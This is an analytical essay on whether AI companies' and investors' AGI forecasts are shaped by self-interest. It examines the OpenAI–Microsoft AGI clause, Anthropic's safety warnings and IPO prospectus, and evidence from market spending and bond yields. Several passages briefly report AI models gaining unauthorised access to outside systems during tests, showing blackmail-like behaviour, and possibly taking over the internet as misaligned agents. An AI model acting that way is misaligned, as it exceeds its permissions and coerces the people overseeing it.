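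On the other hand, Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter rules for small companies not working at the frontier. That makes it less likely that he is trying to shut out start-ups, but it doesn't address the suspicion that he wants to burden OpenAI and Google.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which money and rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces its wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI (CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). Microsoft's executives had few reservations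 at the time because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati).

These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration late. But a declaration would have antagonised Microsoft, which was paying for much of OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI may have benefited more from keeping the option to declare AGI than from using it. A forecast alone did not trigger the clause. If anything, the clause discouraged early forecasts, since telling Microsoft that AGI was two years away meant telling it that its licence might soon lose much of its value.

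In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a definition of AGI that they did not disclose. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would reach AGI under this definition only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2029. The definition made Microsoft much safer, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by announcing an impressive model. OpenAI still stood to gain from meeting the definition early, but it would have needed evidence that its systems could earn that much.

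In December 2024, Data Center Dynamics, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI was considering removing the clause so that Microsoft could invest more. This gave OpenAI a reason to make AGI seem less momentous, and that month Altman called it a "mile marker". Windows Central reported that he expected AGI to "whoosh" past with surprisingly little effect on society.

The next version came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever was sooner. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive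 right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service.

OpenAI still stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from late verification, but Microsoft now had less to lose. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%, so OpenAI would pay Microsoft $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. If verification ended those payments, Microsoft would lose the $2 billion, but its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI would give it a claim to about $540 million of that money. As Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, Microsoft kept most of what it had valued in the partnership. Because of the panel, neither company could settle the question alone.

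On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and the terms of their agreement. OpenAI announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI condition was gone. Under these terms, neither company now gains from AGI arriving early or late.

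If the clause had driven OpenAI's public language, that language should have changed when the terms did, but there is little sign of this. In January 2025, a month after calling AGI a mile marker, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build it. The terms had not changed in between, so they can't explain the shift from playing AGI down to calling it achievable. *AGI Hype* observes that OpenAI also loosened its description of AGI, from systems that outperform people to systems that perform comparably. This change is unlikely to have been preparation for an early declaration, because the contract by then used the profit test.

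After April 2026, OpenAI also kept suggesting that major advances were near. In June, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, it wrote that it saw early signs of AI improving itself in existing systems. It had raised the same subject in December 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted. By June, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and AI had advanced quickly, so it could have had other reasons to keep making these suggestions. But it never declared AGI during the years when doing so might have benefited it.

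### Are the warnings marketing?

On 4 June 2026, days after confidentially filing for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic warned that AI might soon design and build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the company of trying to stir up hype, and that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), both companies issued warnings, released their most powerful models, offered developers free tools and filed to go public within a fortnight.

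The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because leading AI companies raise money and release models so often that almost any warning will come close to a funding round or a release. What Anthropic wrote is more informative.

Much of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* would work well as advertising. By May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a test of how much faster a model could make a small AI training program run, the average speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

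But Anthropic also qualifies several of the post's claims. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In another test, one Claude model judged whether another had suggested a better next step than a human researcher had taken. The best model won 64% of the time at 129 moments that Anthropic had chosen because the researcher was about to go off course. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, models won only about 20% of the time. These caveats would not appear in a simple sales pitch, though admitting weaknesses can also make a pitch more convincing.

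The post gives no date for an AI that builds its successor. Its timeline labels that stage "20XX?", and the only warning in the text is that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", which no outcome could prove wrong. Four weeks earlier, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, had told Axios that such an AI was more likely than not by the end of 2028. If Anthropic wanted to excite investors with an early date, it could have repeated his. The post does give some nearer forecasts, including that in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks, if current trends hold.

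Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think the call for a slowdown was genuine and saw "zero chance" of one. If he is right that there is no chance, Anthropic risked almost nothing by making the offer, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help anyone.

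That autumn, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve AI more slowly. He considered this urgent because he worried that within 6–12 months a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, although "could be capable" makes the forecast hard to score. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. In November, Amodei published a follow-up with principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement.

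Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei's essay partly supports this objection. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if everyone slows together, the leader is likely to stay ahead. But he also committed Anthropic, without waiting for rivals, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. This is a real concession, though a much smaller one than postponing the share sale would have been.

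Other critics object to alarming forecasts in general. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them and governments to join an arms race. *AGI Hype* calls the industry's claims a marketing strategy and a fundraising tool, but concedes that nobody can prove what executives intend and takes no position on when AGI will arrive. One reader replied that they still thought AGI was imminent, even knowing that dishonest people would profit from predicting it. The reply is sound, because a speaker's stake in a claim weakens their testimony but not any separate evidence for it.

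In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander answers the critics with three arguments. He first points out that experts without company ties are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on modern AI, have both campaigned about the danger since 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

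This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear of AI, but it is weak evidence about dates, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still expect AGI in 2060. Alexander's test gives a mixed result on dates. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave much later dates than some company leaders do. But that survey is old and uses a demanding milestone, and the AI Futures Project, which is not an AI company, gives dates about as early as the companies' own. So some people who don't sell AI also give early dates, but the academics support those dates much less than they support the warnings of danger.

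Alexander's second argument is that the founders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei was already discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety. These fears cannot have begun as publicity for a share sale in 2026. But his statements don't establish when he expected AGI. Even if founders are sincere, there may be a selection effect, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found companies to build it.

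The last argument is that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that calls its own product a possible threat to humanity invites regulation and may frighten away customers. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders have been promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", because they want AI left unregulated. They would have little reason to do so if the warnings were good for the whole industry. But rules that hurt the industry could still help its leader, so this argument does not rule out that Anthropic is seeking an advantage over its rivals.

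The argument is also much weaker for early dates than for warnings of danger, because a company can give one without the other. Microsoft's 18-month forecast for office work could appeal to customers and investors without suggesting that the product might escape human control.

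## Why AI companies give late dates or none

An early date can attract regulators as well as investors, so AI companies sometimes have reason to give a later date or none. A late date from a company that profits from early ones is therefore informative only if the company is talking to people it wants to excite. A late date given to a committee deciding whether to license AI may be as self-serving as an early one given to investors.

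### Regulators, governments and the public

Legislators who think dangerous AI is twenty years away have little reason to license it now, and even less to halt its development. But companies can oppose strict rules without giving late dates. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, a few months after saying publicly that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If anything, it is easier to argue that America must keep its lead when AGI seems close.

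Anthropic first asked for light rules and later for stricter ones. Amodei recalls in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 the company already thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons or threaten humanity. It did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so it supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. A company bent on avoiding regulation is unlikely to have asked for this, which weakens the charge a critic could make that the earlier uncertainty was a convenient excuse for delay.

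Alarming statements can bring political trouble, as Anthropic found in September 2026. The engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by promising a bill to ban superintelligence. The investor David Sacks said Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

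The State of AI, a news site, argued that companies pay to suppress this kind of message before a share sale rather than engineer it. It noted that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

Early dates might also encourage a government to take control of AI companies. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that could go into a weapon. Officials who believed that would have a strong reason not to leave such systems in private hands. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared doom talk would prompt the White House to take part of Anthropic and dilute their shares. Others thought the attention was useful before a share sale.

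Companies also have to reassure workers and customers. Amodei reports that many people in the industry see public fear of AI as a marketing problem. He rejects that view and sees a "decent possibility" of lasting job losses, but he also denies being a "prophet of doom" and stresses that Anthropic helps customers do more with the staff they have. A company selling AI to offices wants managers to believe that AI can soon do much of the work, but it doesn't want employees to think their jobs are about to disappear. It can try to satisfy both groups by describing in detail what AI can do today while staying vague about when it will do the rest.

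### Rivals, missed dates and vague terms

If a company announced that it expected AI to design its own successor next spring, it would tell competitors where to put their researchers and chips. Critics could also point to the missed date if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

Amodei's forecasts have become harder to prove wrong. In January 2025 he thought what he calls "powerful AI" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". That sentence has no date, though Semafor reported the same month that he thought powerful AI could be two years away. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the pattern of AI improving predictably with more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer".

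The June forecast points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The end of Amodei's range had therefore moved back by about six months in 17 months, a small slip by the standards of AI forecasting. The condition that the scaling laws keep holding matters more than the slip. If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2028, he can say that the laws stopped holding, because that would look like slower progress.

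A deliberate slowdown could also excuse a missed date. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Both conditions may be sincere, but they make it hard to show that a forecast has failed.

An executive can also avoid giving a date by objecting to the term "AGI". Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was not very useful, partly because people define it so differently. He was right about the definitions, but the remark was also convenient, since OpenAI and Microsoft were still renegotiating their AGI clause. He suggested paying attention to the continuing growth in what models can do, which has no single date to predict.

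Amodei has disliked the term "AGI" since at least 2024, when he called it imprecise in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He instead described "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. That more detailed description makes his forecasts easier to check. But a speaker who rejects "AGI" and offers nothing in its place may be avoiding a forecast.

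### What changes in a securities filing

Executives have more legal freedom in essays and interviews than in the documents they use to sell shares. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1, the registration statement that American companies must submit before they first sell shares to the public. The main part of an S-1 is the prospectus, in which the company tells potential buyers about its business and risks.

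Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstates a fact that matters to investors, or is misleading because it leaves one out, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. According to Direct Message News, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $73 because of a false statement in the prospectus, the buyers' combined losses could reach $9.8 billion.

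An honest forecast that turns out wrong carries less legal risk than a false statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because events disprove it. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. If a company told investors that it expected AI to design its own successor by 2028, while its internal forecasts centred on 2032, it could be sued for leaving those forecasts out. An executive who believes in 2028 partly because it is convenient, and whose staff agree, has much less to fear, so the law deters deliberate misstatement better than motivated belief.

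Companies whose shares already trade publicly have more freedom to make forecasts than companies going public. A 1995 law generally protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and explains what could make it wrong, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from this "safe harbour". Courts may still excuse a forecast in an initial offering if it comes with specific warnings, but the company takes a greater risk by giving a date. Anthropic would also have gained little from putting a date in its prospectus, because investors could already read Amodei's essays.

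American law also limits publicity before a listing. Until a company files publicly, it generally may not offer its shares to the public, and regulators can treat an interview that stirs up interest in the company as an offer. Rule 135 permits a bare announcement. Anthropic relied on it on 1 June 2026, when it disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but gave no price or number of shares.

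These limits did not stop Amodei from forecasting. His June essay cites a report that Anthropic published on 4 June, so the essay must have appeared after the company submitted its draft. He was arguing for legislation, not promoting the shares, which presumably made the essay easier to publish. The publicity rules alone therefore can't explain why a company gives no date.

### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

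The most widely quoted passages of the prospectus discuss much the same future as Amodei's essays but give no date for powerful AI or for AI that builds its successor.

| Subject | Amodei's 2026 essays | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Powerful AI is likely if scaling continues for "a year or two longer" | AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" |
| Self-improving AI | AI that builds better AI could greatly speed up economic growth, and governments should test for the risks | Models increasingly carry out Anthropic's research, and their flaws could spread to later models |
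| Existential risk | AI may become "a threat to humanity", perhaps relatively soon | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks" |

In the passages quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the closest Anthropic comes to a statement about timing is a warning that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. Carpenter considers this kind of language evasive. It protects Anthropic if progress surprises everyone, but it is also a reason to doubt any precise date from its executives, because a company that might not notice an acceleration while it is happening can hardly be sure when one will begin.

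Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound as normal as possible. He points out that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", leaves unclear whether Anthropic's leaders share those concerns. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that CEO Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

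Fear of lawsuits may have softened the wording, but it can't be the whole explanation. Amodei's January essay was not part of any securities filing, yet Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that it warned of catastrophe without speaking plainly or calling for action that would require sacrifice. But Mowshowitz thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, so he would probably find most statements from Anthropic too mild.

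The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence against the charge of downplaying, because companies have good reason to list every harm they can think of. Investors can sue far more easily over a danger the company left out than over one it described. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was 50,400 words long.

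Anthropic could therefore have listed more dangers than it takes seriously and described the worst one more mildly than its leaders would in private. Readers can infer almost nothing about a danger's probability or date from its place on the list.

Companies' disclosures about past events are better evidence than their warnings about possible ones. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a harm as merely possible when it has already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

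The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, had told Axios that as an investor he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. If most investors agree with him, a company can warn of extinction without losing many buyers for its shares, so the warning is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

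### Did policymakers and investors hear different dates?

A company trying to avoid regulation might tell legislators that AGI is decades away and investors that it is close. Anthropic did nearly the reverse. In June 2026 Amodei told policymakers that powerful AI was likely within a year or two if scaling continued, and asked for stricter rules. In October the company gave investors a prospectus whose best-known passages contain no date.

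The comparison is imperfect because the two documents appeared more than four months apart and buyers could sue over only one of them. Both were public, so investors could read the essay and legislators could read the prospectus. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing, arguing that its risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with public markets. A fairer test would compare testimony to legislators with a presentation to investors from the same month, about the same milestone. No such pair is publicly known for a leading AI company. American rules also let companies sound out large investors privately before a listing, so some of the most revealing statements may never become public.

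The safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses Anthropic of a different inconsistency. In a post quoted by Direct Message News, he says its leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while "boasting to prospective investors" that the technology gives them a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus as making self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core business plan, without which Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals. But a company can believe a technology is both dangerous and necessary for the company's survival, and Anthropic had been publicly discussing both the progress and the danger since at least June.

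Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's public promises are in more tension over slowing down. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, as Amodei had promised, but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said Anthropic would "not bend" to business or political pressure. The part of his promise that Direct Message News quotes does not depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic would slow down alone, that is a reason to expect later dates from it, but the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, gives little reason to think it would.

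### What the prospectus shows about dates

The prospectus is good evidence of how much money Anthropic has committed. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, $750 billion is about 11 years of revenue.

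Anthropic would have been reckless to sign such contracts unless it expected demand to grow enormously, but it did not need to expect AGI. If its revenue doubled twice, to about $270 billion a year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. AI that did ordinary office work well might bring in that much a year.

The prospectus is also good evidence that Anthropic depends on automating its own research. Nolan quotes the company's disclosure that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including research on safety. The disclosure shows that Anthropic is trying to automate its research, but not when it expects to succeed. An executive whose median date for AGI was 2028 and one whose median was 2036 could both have approved the prospectus if both thought the company had to automate its research to keep up with rivals.

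Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the safe harbour can protect its later forecasts to investors. If legal risk kept dates out of the prospectus, they may begin to appear in its reports and presentations to shareholders in 2027. If they don't, the other motives for silence will look more important. OpenAI should list its own shares next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and will have to decide what to tell investors under the same rules.

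## Investors, chip makers and short sellers

AI companies aim many of their forecasts at investors, who then make their own. Different investors want different dates. Owners of AI shares gain when other people come to expect fast and profitable progress, while short sellers gain when other people doubt it. Venture firms that oppose regulation want people to expect useful products soon and danger much later. Chip makers need their customers to keep buying for years.

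### Owners of AI shares

Share prices change as soon as investors' beliefs do, so a shareholder can profit from predicting an early date long before anyone can check the prediction. Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive by 2035. In February 2025, at an event in Tokyo with Sam Altman, he said AGI would come sooner than the two to three years he had predicted a few months earlier. SoftBank was then negotiating its largest investment in OpenAI, and it announced at the event a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies.

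In October 2025 Son's SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its stake in OpenAI. The sale suggests that he believes what he says about AI, but he also seemed to believe in WeWork, the office-rental company on which SoftBank lost billions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He disclosed at the time that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so the essay also advertised the firm. By mid-2025 his fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in six months. Its holdings included companies that supply data centres and electricity, which profit as long as others keep building AI infrastructure, so the gain supports his forecast of demand for computing much more than his date for AGI.

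### Useful soon, dangerous much later

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and strict rules would raise their costs. In a June 2023 essay, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Andreessen benefits if legislators believe that powerful AI won't be dangerous, whether they expect AGI early or late.

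In his essay, Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into true believers and people who stand to profit. Opponents of regulation can be divided the same way. We can't tell from his firm's spending which kind Andreessen is, because it would be a sensible investment for either.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has a similar interest, because Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. In July 2026 he said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He also suggested that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage". In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that the security industry was stirring up fear of AI because it had products to launch. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked,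 according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

Huang also has a product to sell. In Axios' *Nvidia's Huang says no chip bust "for a while"* (2026), he argued that the chip industry needed to be five to ten times larger. A sudden halt to AI development would hurt Nvidia, and controls on exports to China already do. Huang has called those controls a failure. He has a reason to make AI sound like ordinary infrastructure, because the case for the controls is stronger if AGI is close.

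Huang's dates fit that interest. In March 2024 he said AI could pass any test people take within five years. On the *No Priors* podcast, he said "god AI" might be biblical or galactic timescales away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. The two forecasts are about different events, so they don't contradict each other, and he may well believe both. Together they give customers a reason to buy now and governments a reason not to worry.

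Nvidia may also pay for some of the demand it forecasts. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia was in preliminary talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic is an Nvidia customer, so it could have spent some of that money on Nvidia's chips.

Cloud companies need demand to last too, because they commit to buildings years ahead. The value of leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet begun rose from $93 billion to $197 billion between June 2025 and March 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

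### Short sellers

Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, held put options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir in September 2025. A put option gains value when the share price falls and expires worthless if the price stays up, so its owner needs investors to lose confidence before the expiry date.

In November 2025 Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming AI chips would stay useful for too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This accounting claim is compatible with early AGI, and rapid progress could help his case by making today's chips obsolete sooner.

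Press reports put Burry's Palantir bet at $912 million, but that was the value of the shares his options covered. He said he had paid $9.2 million for the options. The same month, he stopped managing other people's money, so the public now learns about his bets mainly when he chooses to reveal them. He also launched a paid newsletter, so he now profits from attention as well.

### Does spending reveal a date?

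An executive who wrongly predicts AGI by 2028 may be embarrassed, but a company that builds data centres for customers who never come loses billions. Heavy spending therefore seems to make sense only if the company believes its own forecast.

Wachter and Wachter try to work out what that belief must be. The five biggest spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) put $155 billion into buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. In their model, a company keeps investing until one more dollar of equipment earns just enough to cover its loss of value and the return investors require. If investors require 15% a year and the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, each dollar must earn about 40 cents a year. At that rate, the 2026 spending alone would have to earn about $300 billion a year.

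AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment projected through 2027. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, or a little over one point a year. A boom of that size would be remarkable but wouldn't require AGI.

The paper's most dramatic scenario adds 58 points by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which produces a range of outcomes matching the industry's forecasts. Citing the 58 points as independent support for those forecasts therefore counts the same opinions twice. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* also points out that the method assumes AI companies judge their own prospects accurately.

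Investors can also back a company without thinking AGI is likely. If success would multiply their money by 50, a 5% chance of success is worth two and a half times the stake. An investment like this shows that the investor takes AGI seriously, but their median date for it could still be 2060.

Other investors plan to sell before anyone finds out. A fund that buys a share at $100, hoping to sell it for $150 next year, only has to predict how excited other buyers will be. This makes share prices sensitive to talk. Randall reported that AI shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. But the analyst Gil Luria doubted investors would mind such calls unless companies stopped buying computing power and training models.

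Some of the money at risk belongs to lenders and to fund managers' clients. The largest cloud companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on pace for far more in 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). If AI disappoints badly enough, lenders will share the loss. Fund managers usually keep part of their clients' gains but don't repay losses, so a long shot appeals more to them than to their clients.

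The spending is still informative, because the five companies are risking a great deal of their shareholders' money on equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year and so has to pay for itself quickly. It is good evidence that they expect enormous demand for AI over the next three to five years, but much weaker evidence that they expect AGI in that time.

### Interest rates as a forecast

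Government bonds might give a less partisan forecast, since governments don't issue them to promote AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

An extra dollar matters less to people when they are rich. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings. If people expect AI to kill everyone, they also have little reason to save. Rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring riches or extinction.

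The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, which increases with the risk of dying. σ is how willing people are to shift consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

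Investors are not certain of either outcome, and this uncertainty makes a large difference. The table applies the same model to a ten-year bond, assuming growth will either stay at 1% or jump to 30% in five years.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

The rate rises slowly at first because people still want savings in case growth stays ordinary, which is when they would need the money most. In the same model, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add only about one percentage point to the rate.

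The actual ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If the model is roughly right, investors do not give explosive growth by 2031 a 50% chance. But we can't conclude that they give it a 10% chance, because nobody knows what the yield would be without AI. The yield had also risen from 2.63% in just ten days, a change about a third as large as the gap between the table's first two rows.

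These rates are also consistent with some early dates for AGI. A speaker who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks businesses will take decades to adopt it would not expect 30% growth by 2031.

### Why rates have risen

Real rates have climbed in recent years, and some investors credit AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth (about 14% of the total rise) to hopes of faster productivity growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). ING also noted that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, which did not lead to explosive growth.

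People with a stake in AI shares may prefer explanations of market moves that are optimistic about AI. Yasmin reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, thought the bond market might be "sniffing out" a productivity boom. His firm was also recommending chip shares.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term interest rates on government deficits rather than AI. If AI had been holding up the interest rate that markets implied for the decade starting in 2036, that rate should have fallen when AI shares fell in early November, but it did not. A single week is weak evidence, especially as a strong jobs report that Friday pushed some yields up. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after new American tariffs and the start of the war with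 Iran.

A test over a longer period also counts against AI as the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each major AI release. If AI news had caused the rise, the total should have been positive, but it was between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. News about deficits accounted for only about 20% of the rise, so the result gives Brooks limited support. The data also end before the 2026 increase he was explaining.

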